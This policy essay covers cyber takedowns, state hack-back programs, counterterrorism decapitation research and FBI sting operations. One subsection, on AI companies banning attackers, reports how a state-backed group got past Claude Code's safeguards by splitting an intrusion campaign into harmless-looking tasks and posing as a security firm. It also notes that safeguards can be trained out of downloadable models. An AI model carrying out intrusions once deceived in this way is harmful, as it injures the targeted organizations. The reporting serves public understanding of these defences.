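Britain also operates in foreign networks, but describes this differently. Its National Cyber Force, founded in 2020, combines military personnel with staff from the intelligence services, chiefly GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the force says it often tries to change how an opponent thinks and feels, an approach it calls the "doctrine of cognitive effect". For example, it may make a terrorist group's messages unreliable so that members stop trusting their phones or each other.

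Such an operation can work best if the target never realizes that anyone interfered. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but the theory of agreed competition requires rivals to learn each other's limits, and a rival cannot learn Britain's from an operation if it does not know that Britain acted. The force describes its operations as accountable, precise and calibrated, and ministers approve them, but it publishes so little about individual cases that its results are even harder for outsiders to judge than Cyber Command's.

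Japan had to change its laws first, partly because its constitution protects the secrecy of communications. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation, taking effect in stages until 2027, on what the government calls active cyber defense. The government may collect technical data, such as internet addresses, from traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but may not read the content of messages. Traffic that stays within Japan is exempt. Operators of essential services such as electricity and railways must report intrusions.

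The police may then enter and disable a server that hackers are using for a serious attack, even if it is abroad. The armed forces can take over against particularly sophisticated attackers if the prime minister orders it. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, but in an emergency officials may inform it afterward.

The United States sped up its operations in 2018 by letting the defense secretary approve more of them alone, whereas Japan has an outside commission review an operation before officials act on a server. The Japanese procedure is more likely to prevent a mistake like the No-IP seizure. It is also slower, and a hacker who changes servers every few hours may be gone before the commission has met.

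## Taking down criminal infrastructure, and whether companies may hack back

Many criminal hackers live in countries that will not arrest them, but their servers are often in countries where police or companies can take them down. Unlike Cyber Command's operations, most takedowns go through a court. They can be very effective for a few weeks, and much of the debate is about what happens afterward.

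### How a takedown works

The usual target is a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control through a smaller number of servers. A takedown has five steps:

1. Map the servers. Analysts run the malicious program on a test computer and record the addresses it contacts. They need the backup servers too, because an infected computer that loses contact with one server tries the next.
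2. Obtain court orders. In the United States, a judge can act before the operators hear of the case, since a warning would let them move their servers. Against the botnet TrickBot, Microsoft argued partly that the criminals had infringed its copyright by using its code.
3. Seize or redirect. Hosting companies switch servers off, and domain registrars point the criminals' domain names to a machine that the defenders control, called a sinkhole. Infected computers then contact the sinkhole, which shows the defenders where the victims are.
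4. Clean the infected computers. If they stay infected, criminals who regain contact have their network back.
5. Arrest the operators, or publish their names if no one can arrest them.

Redirecting traffic is risky for bystanders, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains showed.

### TrickBot's quick recovery

TrickBot began in 2016 as a program for stealing bank passwords and grew into a network of more than a million computers that helped spread ransomware. In the fall of 2020, Cyber Command and Microsoft attacked it separately, because both feared ransomware would disrupt the presidential election.

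Cyber Command's operation was an early case of defend forward. Starting on September 21, it sent infected computers a false configuration file that replaced the address of the criminals' server with the computer's own, so each computer tried to connect to itself instead of the server. TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted almost 10,000 downloads of the file, or about 1 percent of the network.

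Microsoft announced its takedown of TrickBot on October 12. SecurityWeek reported that three days later, researchers at the company Intel 471 found TrickBot working normally again. Microsoft disabled the replacement servers as they appeared. By October 18 it had taken down 62 of the 69 original servers and 58 of 59 new ones, according to SecurityWeek, and the remaining new servers were having trouble responding to infected computers.

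That left eight of 128 servers, which were enough for TrickBot to recover. HSToday dates the first hints of recovery to late October. On October 28, US agencies warned hospitals about ransomware from criminals who used TrickBot and a newer program, BazarLoader, so the gang was also shifting to other tools. SiliconANGLE's *Despite being targeted by Microsoft, Trickbot has returned from the dead* (2021) describes a new TrickBot campaign that was under way by July 2021.

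The share of servers removed was a poor measure of the damage because the operators still had the computers they had infected, their software and their staff. Intel 471 thought they also had backups and continuity plans, and called cybercriminals "students of takedowns". Officials had not expected to destroy the network for good and may have gained the few weeks they wanted before the election. TrickBot's operators retired it in early 2022, when security software had become good at detecting it.

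### Emotet and Operation Endgame

The takedown of Emotet, another botnet that delivered other criminals' malware, went much further. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred servers at once and redirected infected computers to machines under police control. German police then sent those computers an update, which deleted Emotet on April 25. The US Justice Department had counted 1.6 million infected computers in the ten months before the takedown.

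Emotet disappeared for almost ten months. In November 2021, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point saw computers infected with TrickBot begin to install it again. According to Check Point's monthly index, Emotet affected about 6 percent of organizations worldwide in both January 2021 and January 2022.

One botnet that survived its takedown had therefore revived another. This is a good reason to attack several botnets at once, as European and American police have done since 2024 in Operation Endgame.

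| Round | Some of the targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Bumblebee | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, DanaBot, Qakbot | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |

Endgame's results are harder to judge than Emotet's because the police mostly published what they had seized, not infection counts from before and after. Some targets came back. Researchers saw Bumblebee again in October 2024, five months after the first round, and the police targeted it again in the second. DanaBot returned with a new version six months after its takedown. In the second round, the police also issued 20 arrest warrants and named suspects, which makes it harder for those people to travel or find partners.

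### LockBit's lost reputation

LockBit rented out its ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into companies and shared the ransom with the gang. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and their partners seized 34 of LockBit's servers. They also took over the website where LockBit threatened its victims and used it to publish information about the gang, including evidence that it had kept data victims had paid it to delete. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian.

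LockBit had a new website within five days. Its servers recovered faster than Emotet's, but many of its affiliates did not come back. The British agency found that the number of active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and that average monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent. Ransom payments to LockBit fell by about 79 percent in the second half of 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Even this damage was not permanent, as the gang released a new version of its software in September 2025.

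Some of LockBit's affiliates moved to rivals such as RansomHub after the takedown, and ransomware gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. But Chainalysis found that total ransom payments fell by 35 percent, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The takedown probably caused some of that drop rather than only moving criminals to other gangs, although more victims were also refusing to pay, and another large gang, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024 after cheating an affiliate.

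Takedowns, like Cyber Command's operations, seem to hinder criminals longest when they remove something that is slow to replace. Criminals can rent a new server in an hour, but Emotet's operators needed months and another gang's help to rebuild their network of infected computers. Affiliates who fear that the police are reading their messages may never return. Four operations are too few to prove this, and the police also chose their methods to suit each target.

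### The FBI's plan for more frequent operations

The FBI published its first public cyber strategy in September 2026. The strategy targets the people, infrastructure, money and tools that hackers depend on, preferably several at once. The agency or company with the best access or legal authority leads each stage of an operation. The FBI also plans to use AI tools to map criminals' servers and analyze malware, with humans reviewing the work.

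The main change is the pace of operations. The Record's *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* reports that the bureau had carried out 50 such operations since the start of 2025. Brett Leatherman, who leads its cyber division, wants consequential ones far more often than "half a dozen times a year". Frequent takedowns make sense against networks that recover quickly. If a botnet needs ten days to recover, one takedown a year keeps it offline 3 percent of the time, while one a month keeps it offline a third of the time. But acting sooner can also mean giving up the chance to watch a server until its owner makes a mistake.

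Leatherman intends to measure success by arrests, money recovered and victims helped. None of these shows how soon the criminals start again. One of the 50 operations, carried out with Microsoft in May 2025, targeted Lumma, a program that steals passwords. The security company Trend Micro found that by July Lumma was attacking about as many accounts as usual.

### When AI companies ban attackers

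An AI company can cut off an attacker's access to its model without a court order, because the model runs on the company's own servers. It can also read the attacker's instructions to the model, so it may learn about an attack while the attacker is still preparing it.

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned the accounts and notified the targets and the authorities. In November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them before the ban. Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The attackers had got around its safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. The ban ended the campaign on Anthropic's servers.

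Banned users can open new accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. The same month, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

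Openly downloadable models put a firmer limit on what a ban can achieve. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one privately, and its developer cannot see the instructions, close an account or recall the copies. Users can also train away many of its safeguards. A capable attacker who is banned from a closed model therefore loses only the advantage it has over the best downloadable one. If downloadable models match today's best closed model within a year, a ban from that model delays the attacker by a year at most.

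### Why companies may not hack back

Microsoft needed a judge's permission because American law forbids hacking back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to deliberately damage one by sending it code. The Act has no exception for victims, so even a company that can see its stolen files on a thief's server may not log in and delete them.

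Supporters of hacking back argue that the law protects attackers instead of their victims. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, and notes that some victims have intelligence capabilities close to a government's. Companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and often see an attack first, while the police cannot pursue every case. Hoffman and Nyikos point out that companies around the world are already hacking back or considering it, without clear international rules. Supporters can take this as a reason to permit and regulate the practice. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, which never passed, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to gather evidence or interrupt an attack if they told the FBI first.

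Opponents worry most about mistakes, since attackers often work through the computers of innocent third parties, such as the dental clinic in the waterworks example. A company acting alone also has an incentive to strike on too little evidence if it won't have to pay for all the damage it does. Suppose that wiping a server would save the company $1 million if the server belongs to the attacker, but would do $4 million of damage if it belongs to a hospital. Under the rule for striking on uncertain evidence, the company should wipe the server only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the server is the attacker's. But if it expects to pay only $1 million for a mistake, it will profit on average from acting when it is just over 50 percent sure. Hacking back can also destroy evidence, or draw a government into a dispute that a company started.

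### The presidential memorandum of August 2026

On August 12, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to set up a program in which private companies hack foreign criminals on its behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) limits the program to American companies that pass a review of their skills, staff and security and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract.

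The companies may carry out surveillance operations, in which they secretly enter a system to collect information, and effects operations, in which they disrupt, manipulate or destroy systems or data. A company proposes a target, perhaps using information from businesses that criminals have attacked. Other agencies check whether the operation would interfere with their own work. Two directors, one from each department, then review the plan, and the company may act only after they approve it in writing. If the company finds that it has hit an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report this.

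The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that the memorandum does not make clear whether anyone else may approve such an operation.

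These controls make the program more like ordinary government contracting than hacking back. They also serve a legal purpose, because the administration is relying on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawfully authorized activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies to cover companies that work for them. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers such companies.

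Aspen Digital rejects the comparison with contractors. Governments once licensed privateers, private ships that attacked enemy vessels, and made them post a bond for good behavior. Aspen Digital argues that if the program needs such a bond, it is using the privateer model. Pay may be the bigger difference between privateers and these companies. Privateers kept a share of what they captured, but the government has not decided how to compensate the companies, as Hardy (2026) points out in *Missed the Marque*. Paying them per operation would encourage them to propose doubtful targets.

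### Attribution, liability and retaliation

The program covers only groups that are not part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A Russian gang that does occasional favors for the intelligence services would still qualify as a target. CSIS reads the memorandum more strictly than it is worded, as forbidding attacks on any group associated with a state.

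The presumption saves time, since CSIS estimates that working out a gang's ties to a government could take months, and the chance to act may pass before then. But it also means that a lack of evidence of such ties counts in favor of an attack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, observes that criminals are especially hard to distinguish from the state in Russia. Moscow might see an attack on a gang it uses as an attack on itself, whatever Washington had assumed.

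Companies worry about lawsuits and prosecution. The exemption in American federal law does not bind foreign courts, and the memorandum does not address state laws, insurance or claims by bystanders. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity, but Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court decision that denies immunity for acts the government did not specifically authorize. An AI agent that exceeded its instructions could therefore leave its company liable. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) adds that the government generally cannot promise to cover unlimited losses, although it can cover some "unusually hazardous" risks.

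CSIS recommends blanket legal protection for the first year. This would attract companies but remove much of their reason to be careful, so the directors' review would matter more.

Criminals may also strike back. Companies told CSIS researchers and others that they feared for their staff, particularly if the targets included Mexican drug cartels. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns of more cyberattacks on participating companies, and of escalation by states that work with criminals. The pilot program that CSIS suggests, in which companies seize criminals' cryptocurrency, would be a cautious way to begin, because a mistaken seizure is easier to reverse than the destruction of a server.

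The directors had until October 11 to write the program's procedures. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still moving to staff the program's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Those gaps could determine which companies join. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at companies large enough to make a difference to stay away while the legal and operational risks are so poorly defined.

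## Removing leaders and mapping networks in counterterrorism

Criminals can replace a server within hours, but a terrorist group may need months to find another good bomb maker. Counterterrorism forces therefore concentrate on people. Decapitation means killing or capturing an organization's leaders to weaken it, and governments have done this often enough for researchers to study its effects statistically. In Iraq, US special operations forces instead targeted the enemy's middle managers and tried to remove them faster than the enemy could replace them.

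### The targeting cycle in Iraq

For *The Irreducible Minimum*, Shultz (2018) interviewed the commanders who fought al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group's bomb workshops, financial units and media centers each had their own managers. In 2003 the commanders were hunting a short list of Saddam Hussein's former officials, and they soon found that a few excellent raids a month made no difference to the growing insurgency.

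They turned to a cycle that Small Wars Journal lists as find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate. Suppose an informer names a man who carries money for a bomb-making cell (find). Aircraft watch his house and follow his car until the force knows where he will be (fix), and soldiers seize him at night (finish). They question him and search his phone, papers and computer (exploit). Analysts match the phone's contacts with intercepted calls and notice a second house that he visited every week (analyze). They send the address to other teams (disseminate), and one team starts the next cycle there.

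*Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) calls exploiting and analyzing intelligence the main effort. The special operations forces it describes usually preferred capturing people to killing them, because prisoners could explain how the organization worked. Surveillance aircraft could not search a city for suspects because their cameras covered only a small area at a time, so they needed a lead from an informer, a prisoner or an intercepted call. The forces then kept several aircraft watching the same few targets around the clock. They spent more than 600 hours watching the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, before an airstrike killed him in 2006.

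Speed matters because a prisoner's associates will change their phones and houses once they hear of his arrest. If the next raid comes the same night, they have to react to the Americans instead of planning attacks. But raiding a house at once gives up the chance to see who else visits it. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because a raid on the wrong house yields a phone full of innocent people's numbers, and a force in a hurry may not notice. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, US forces watched a man from the air for eight hours and still reached the wrong conclusion about him.

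The force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, and kept up roughly that monthly rate into 2009. The effect of such an increase depends on how long the enemy takes to fill a post:

empty posts = managers removed per month × months needed to replace each one

If half of the raids remove a manager and each replacement takes two months, 18 raids a month keep 18 posts empty, and 300 raids a month keep 300 empty. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force, told Shultz that the replacements were also younger and less experienced.

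### The disputed credit for the fall in violence

Insurgents carried out more than 1,400 significant attacks a week in September 2006, nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007 and fewer than 200 by the end of 2009. The raids had reached their full rate almost a year before the 2007 peak. McChrystal's team leaders, who were judging their own work, said they could tell by the end of 2006 that the group was weakening.

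Shultz names three other causes: a new strategy of protecting civilians, the "surge" of 30,000 more American troops, and the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, in *Testing the Surge* (2012), compared records of 193,264 violent incidents with the accounts of 70 officers. They concluded that the surge and the Awakening succeeded only because they reinforced each other. American troops protected the Sunnis who changed sides. According to a policy brief from the Belfer Center, those Sunnis revealed who the remaining insurgents were and where they hid.

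That information would have helped the raiders as well, which makes it hard to separate the raids' contribution from the Awakening's. The raids probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long criticized Biddle and his coauthors for mentioning but not testing the theory that the raids had broken the insurgency. In the same exchange, *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013), Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues gave more credit to a cease-fire that the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared in late August 2007. Recorded civilian deaths fell from 2,390 that month to 1,287 in September. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, argue that violence had generally peaked before the surge.

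In 2010 the Americans and Iraqis killed or captured 26 of the group's leaders, including the top two, but the group recovered. American forces left in 2011, which ended the raids, and the Iraqi government gave jobs to fewer than 10,000 of the more than 90,000 Awakening fighters. Some of the others joined the insurgents. In 2014 the group, now calling itself the Islamic State, captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

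### Why some networks break and others don't

In a hypothetical group of 13 people, a leader directs three lieutenants, and each lieutenant directs three fighters. Members know only their own superior and subordinates. In a second group of 13, the members form a ring, and each knows only the two people next to them. The table shows the largest number of people who can still pass messages to one another after the police make arrests.

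| People arrested | Leader and lieutenants | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 13 |
| The leader (in the ring, anyone) | 4 | 12 |
| One lieutenant (in the ring, anyone) | 9 | 12 |
| All three lieutenants (in the ring, any three) | 1 | 4 or more |

The leader knows only the three lieutenants, while each lieutenant knows four people. Arresting the leader leaves three working cells, but arresting the lieutenants isolates the other ten people, including the leader. This is an argument for targeting middle managers, as the Americans did in Iraq. In the ring, no arrest does more damage than any other, but communication is slower because a message may have to pass along six links, compared with at most four in the hierarchy.

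Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), studied the same effect in simulated networks of 10,000 members. In a scale-free network, most members have only a few links and a small number have very many. Removing 5 percent of the members at random did not lengthen the average path between those who remained, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. Removing the best-connected 18 percent broke the network into disconnected groups. In a network whose members all had about the same number of links, removing the best-connected ones lengthened the paths about as much as removing members at random.

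Unlike the simulated networks, real groups can replace lost connections. A fighter who has lost his lieutenant may reconnect through a cousin in another cell. Investigators also see only part of a network, and the person with the most recorded calls may be the most careless with his phone rather than the most important member.

### Three studies of decapitation

The political scientists Jenna Jordan, Patrick Johnston and Bryan Price have done the best-known statistical work on whether decapitation succeeds, and they disagree. Jordan's 2009 study covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004. In her summary for the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, she concluded that decapitation is ineffective and can be counterproductive. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), and Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), both concluded that it helps.

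| | Jordan, 2009 | Johnston | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 96 organizations, 1945–2004 | 118 attempts on top leaders in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 |
| Compared with | Groups that never lost a leader | Attempts that failed | Groups that had not lost a leader |
| Measure of success | Collapse within two years | End of the campaign, or government victory, in the same year | End of the group at any later time |
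| Result | Groups that lost leaders collapsed less often | End 27 percentage points likelier, victory 32 points likelier | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |

The comparison groups explain part of the disagreement. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) quotes a journalist's summary of Jordan's figures, in which 53 percent of the groups that lost leaders collapsed, compared with 70 percent of those that didn't. But a group that collapses in its first year has little time to lose a leader, so short-lived groups mostly fall into the second category, which would make removing leaders look useless even if it worked.

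Price objected that collapse within two years is too strict a test. In her review of both articles, Jordan (2012) replied that only 30 percent of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader ended within two years. She added that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it.

Governments also often catch leaders when a group is already failing and its members have begun to inform on one another, so the arrest may be a result of the group's decline rather than its cause. To address this, Johnston compared the 46 attempts that removed a leader with those that failed, reasoning that luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it but became only mildly ill. Successful and failed attempts took place in broadly similar countries and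 terrain, and the failures had no clear effect on the campaigns.

This is the most convincing of the three designs, but luck may not fully explain which attempts removed the leader. Raids and sweeps succeeded 64 percent of the time and bombs only 29 percent, and a government that can raid a rebel camp may already be winning. Johnston's result held when he adjusted for the method of attack, but he could not rule out that a well-placed informer raised the chance of both catching the leader and winning the war.

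The type of group also matters, though the researchers disagree on how. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2010), Jordan found that decapitation broke up groups of fewer than 25 members 54 percent of the time and groups of more than 10,000 members 9 percent of the time. Fair Observer reports that Price found that size made no difference and that religious groups were less resilient, whereas Jordan had found them more resilient. Both found that decapitation has little effect on groups more than 20 years old.

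Jordan's 2014 article *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* attributed such survival to bureaucracy and popular support. A group with written rules and separate departments can promote a deputy, and sympathizers supply money and recruits no matter who is in charge. Her 2019 book, the subject of a Texas National Security Review roundtable (2021), added ideology as a third source of resilience and expanded the data to more than 1,000 incidents and 180 groups. The leadership of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, survived 81 of those incidents, according to a review from NDU Press (2023).

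The case of Peru's Shining Path guerrillas can support either side of the debate over whether removing leaders works. Johnston writes that the capture of their leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992 crippled the group, while Jordan blames its decline mainly on weak organization and the loss of public support.

### Mexican cartels

Breaking up a group does not always reduce violence. Mexico began a campaign against the leaders of its drug cartels in December 2006. Gabriela Calderón and three colleagues studied the results in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015). Leaders are often captured or killed in places that are already becoming more violent, so the researchers compared each affected municipality with a weighted average of others that had followed the same trend beforehand.

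Cartel-related killings rose after a leader's capture or death, mostly within six months. Murders among the rest of the population rose for longer. Removing lieutenants increased violence only along the smuggling routes.

Price's theory helps explain why cartels differ from terrorist groups. He argues that terrorist leaders are hard to replace because they hold followers together with a cause, whereas a business built on profit can attract a successor with money. Several candidates may want to lead a cartel, and they and rival cartels fight for control. After US agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, in July 2024, his followers went to war with another faction. The state of Sinaloa had more than three times as many murders in the following year as in the year before. When Mexican soldiers killed Nemesio Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, in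 February 2026, its gunmen burned vehicles and blocked roads across much of the country within hours.

### The strikes on Hezbollah and other groups since 2024

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, targeted both the leaders and the middle ranks. On September 17 and 18, 2024, thousands of the group's pagers and radios exploded, wounding about 3,000 people, including bystanders. On September 27 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah for 32 years, and a few days later it killed his likely successor.

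Hezbollah named a new leader in late October and fired about 250 rockets on November 24, one of its heaviest barrages of the war. Three days later it accepted a cease-fire, although it had long insisted that the war in Gaza must end first. The strikes probably contributed to this change, but Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon and destroyed many of the group's rockets, so the size of the strikes' effect is as uncertain as that of the raids in Iraq. Hezbollah attacked Israel again in March 2026, after Israel and the United States went to war with Iran.

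Hamas lost three of its most senior leaders between July and October 2024. It agreed to a cease-fire in January 2025, but fighting resumed in March and continued until a second cease-fire in October. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first strikes of the 2026 war, and a council of clerics replaced him with his son within about ten days.

All of this fits the earlier research. Hezbollah was 42 years old in 2024 and Hamas 37, and both had the bureaucracy and popular support that Jordan associates with survival, so we can infer little from their survival about younger, weaker groups. It is also too soon to measure the long-term effects that interest Price.

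### Enemies without leaders or with instant replacements

Price states that decapitation works only if the leader matters to the organization and a successor is hard to find. Lone attackers have no organization to decapitate, and groups without a strong center may also be hard to break this way. In Jordan's case studies, groups that were already decentralized coped better with losing a leader. Johnston doubts that a group becomes stronger by decentralizing after such a loss, because scattered cells find it harder to organize large attacks.

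The formula shows that the number of empty posts depends heavily on replacement time. If a force removes 150 managers a month and each replacement takes two months, 300 posts are empty at any time. If each replacement takes one day, only five are. A computer program that can start a new copy of itself in a minute would leave almost no posts empty, unless the defenders removed all the copies at nearly the same time.

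Capturing one member can still lead to the rest. A seized copy of a program may contain the passwords and addresses that other copies use, just as a prisoner's phone contains his contacts. Replaceable members may also all depend on something that is harder to replace. If all 13 people in the ring are paid from one bank account, freezing it would stop them until they found another source of money, even though no single arrest would do much damage.

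## Stopping lone attackers before they act

A lone attacker has no accomplices to arrest or turn into informers, and he sends no orders to intercept. Some extremists recommend working alone for this reason. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) quotes the American white supremacist Louis Beam, who argued that organizations with a chain of command are "easy prey for government infiltration, entrapment, and destruction of the personnel involved".

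In the American court records that Smith and colleagues studied, lone plotters failed more often than groups of four or more. People who plot alone have to do everything themselves, and many tell others about their plans.

### What lone attackers tell other people

Researchers call it leakage when someone planning an attack reveals this to a third party. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. In 64 percent of the cases, the person had told family or friends that he intended to engage in terrorism. In 79 percent, other people knew about his extremist beliefs.

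The sample includes foiled plots, some of which probably failed because the plotter talked, so 64 percent may be too high for lone attackers in general. But leakage also seems to be common before attacks that nobody stops. *Killing All Infidels*, a study of prosecution files from 27 Islamist attacks in Germany, found leakage by 96 percent of the 48 offenders. Its broad definition counts an interest in similar crimes as well as statements about the offender's own plans.

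These figures show how many attackers leaked, but a police officer with a tip needs to know how likely a person who leaks is to attack. The German researchers also examined 52 people who had leaked but did not carry out an attack. They chose this group for comparison, so its size does not show how common such people are. Surely far more people talk about killing than kill anyone.

Personal traits are a worse guide to who will attack than leakage (revealing the plan to others). *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed, to have a criminal record or a diagnosed mental disorder, and to have served in the military, but millions of harmless people also fit each description.

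Many attacks on schools have been stopped because the plotters leaked their plans. The US Secret Service studied 67 foiled plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018 for its report *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021). More than nine in ten plotters had talked or written about their plans, and about three-quarters of the plots were discovered that way. Friends and classmates were the most likely to notice, and they reported remarks, text messages and online posts. Parents and school staff reported other plots. In Everett, Washington, in February 2018, a grandmother read her 18-year-old grandson's journal, found plans for a school shooting and a rifle in a guitar case, and called the police.

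Because all 67 plots failed, the study cannot show how often a warning fails to prevent an attack. An earlier Secret Service study of completed school attacks found that most of the attackers had also revealed their intentions. Stopping an attack often depends on the person who hears about the plan reporting it, and on someone acting on the report.

### How a sting works

Police often can't arrest anyone on a tip alone, because wishing for a massacre is not a crime. In a sting, undercover officers or informers offer the suspect a chance to commit the crime while police control the situation.

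The case of Mohamed Osman Mohamud, a student in Oregon, followed the usual steps:

1. Tip: In 2009 his father told the FBI that he was worried about his son's turn to extremism. Agents also learned that Mohamud was exchanging emails with a man they took for a terrorist recruiter.
2. Undercover contact: In June 2010 an agent wrote to Mohamud, pretending to be an associate of that man. When they met in July, the agent asked what he was willing to do for the cause, and by the agent's account he wanted to become "operational". The FBI's recorder failed at this meeting, which his lawyers later made much of.
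3. Planning: Mohamud proposed bombing the lighting of Portland's Christmas tree. The agents pointed out that children would be there, which gave him a chance to back out. He bought some of the parts, and they set off a small real bomb together in the countryside.
4. Fake weapon: In November the agents showed him a van full of harmless imitation explosives.
5. Arrest: He dialed the number that he thought would detonate the bomb, then dialed it again, and the FBI arrested him.

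A jury convicted him in 2013, and he received a 30-year sentence. The van never put the public in danger. Prosecutors had recordings of nearly everything except the first meeting.

Stings of this kind became a standard method after the September 11 attacks. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, built a database of American terrorism prosecutions. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, 317 of the database's 580 cases, or 55 percent, involved an informer or undercover agent. The share that were stings is presumably lower, because some informers only listen and report.

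### The entrapment objection

Critics say many stings lead people to commit crimes they would not otherwise have committed. Most of the 317 cases showed signs of entrapment. In some, informers offered reluctant suspects hundreds of thousands of dollars or pestered them until they agreed. Norris (2019) quotes Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the FBI had "created terrorists out of law-abiding individuals".

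The best-known example is James Cromitie, a poor man in Newburgh, New York. An FBI informant offered him $250,000, and in 2009 he and three others planted fake bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx. Judge Colleen McMahon sentenced him to 25 years, the legal minimum, but wrote that "only the government could have made a terrorist out of Mr. Cromitie". Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk open their article with this passage. McMahon ordered the release of all four men in 2023 and 2024.

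Prosecutors reply that a man who tries to detonate what he believes is a real bomb in a crowd has shown he is willing to kill. They argue that if the FBI had not answered him, a real terrorist might have. American federal law largely supports this view, because a defendant who shows that the government induced the crime can still be convicted if prosecutors prove he was already predisposed to commit it.

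To prove that a defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, prosecutors often use what the defendant wrote on social media before the sting began. Aziz (2023), who examined 646 federal terrorism cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021, objects that such posts are usually lawful speech. An angry post is also weak evidence of predisposition, because many people who write one never do anything violent.

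The entrapment defense has contributed to acquittals in only a few terrorism cases. But Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, found that it had also contributed to hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences, and that prosecutors had sometimes dropped charges rather than risk losing to it at a retrial.

### How many targets could have acted without help

Whether a sting prevented an attack depends on what the suspect would have done if the FBI had left him alone. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk mention views at both extremes, from a report that called only 1 percent of terrorism prosecutions "real" terrorism to defenders of the government who come close to saying that nobody can entrap a terrorist.

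The journalist Trevor Aaronson counted 158 people charged after FBI stings. In 49 of these cases (31 percent), an agent provocateur working for the FBI had instigated the plot. Knowing who instigated a plot does not establish whether the defendant would have attacked without the sting. Someone who thought of a plot himself might have had no idea how to build a bomb, and someone who merely accepted an informer's plan might have bought a gun the next year.

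If 5 percent of the people caught in stings would otherwise have carried out an attack, a hundred stings would prevent five attacks and send 95 people to prison for crimes they would never have committed alone. The true percentage is unknown, and it surely varies with how the FBI chooses its targets and how hard it pushes them. A sting helps identify dangerous people only if harmless people rarely go along with it, and each added inducement makes harmless people more likely to do so.

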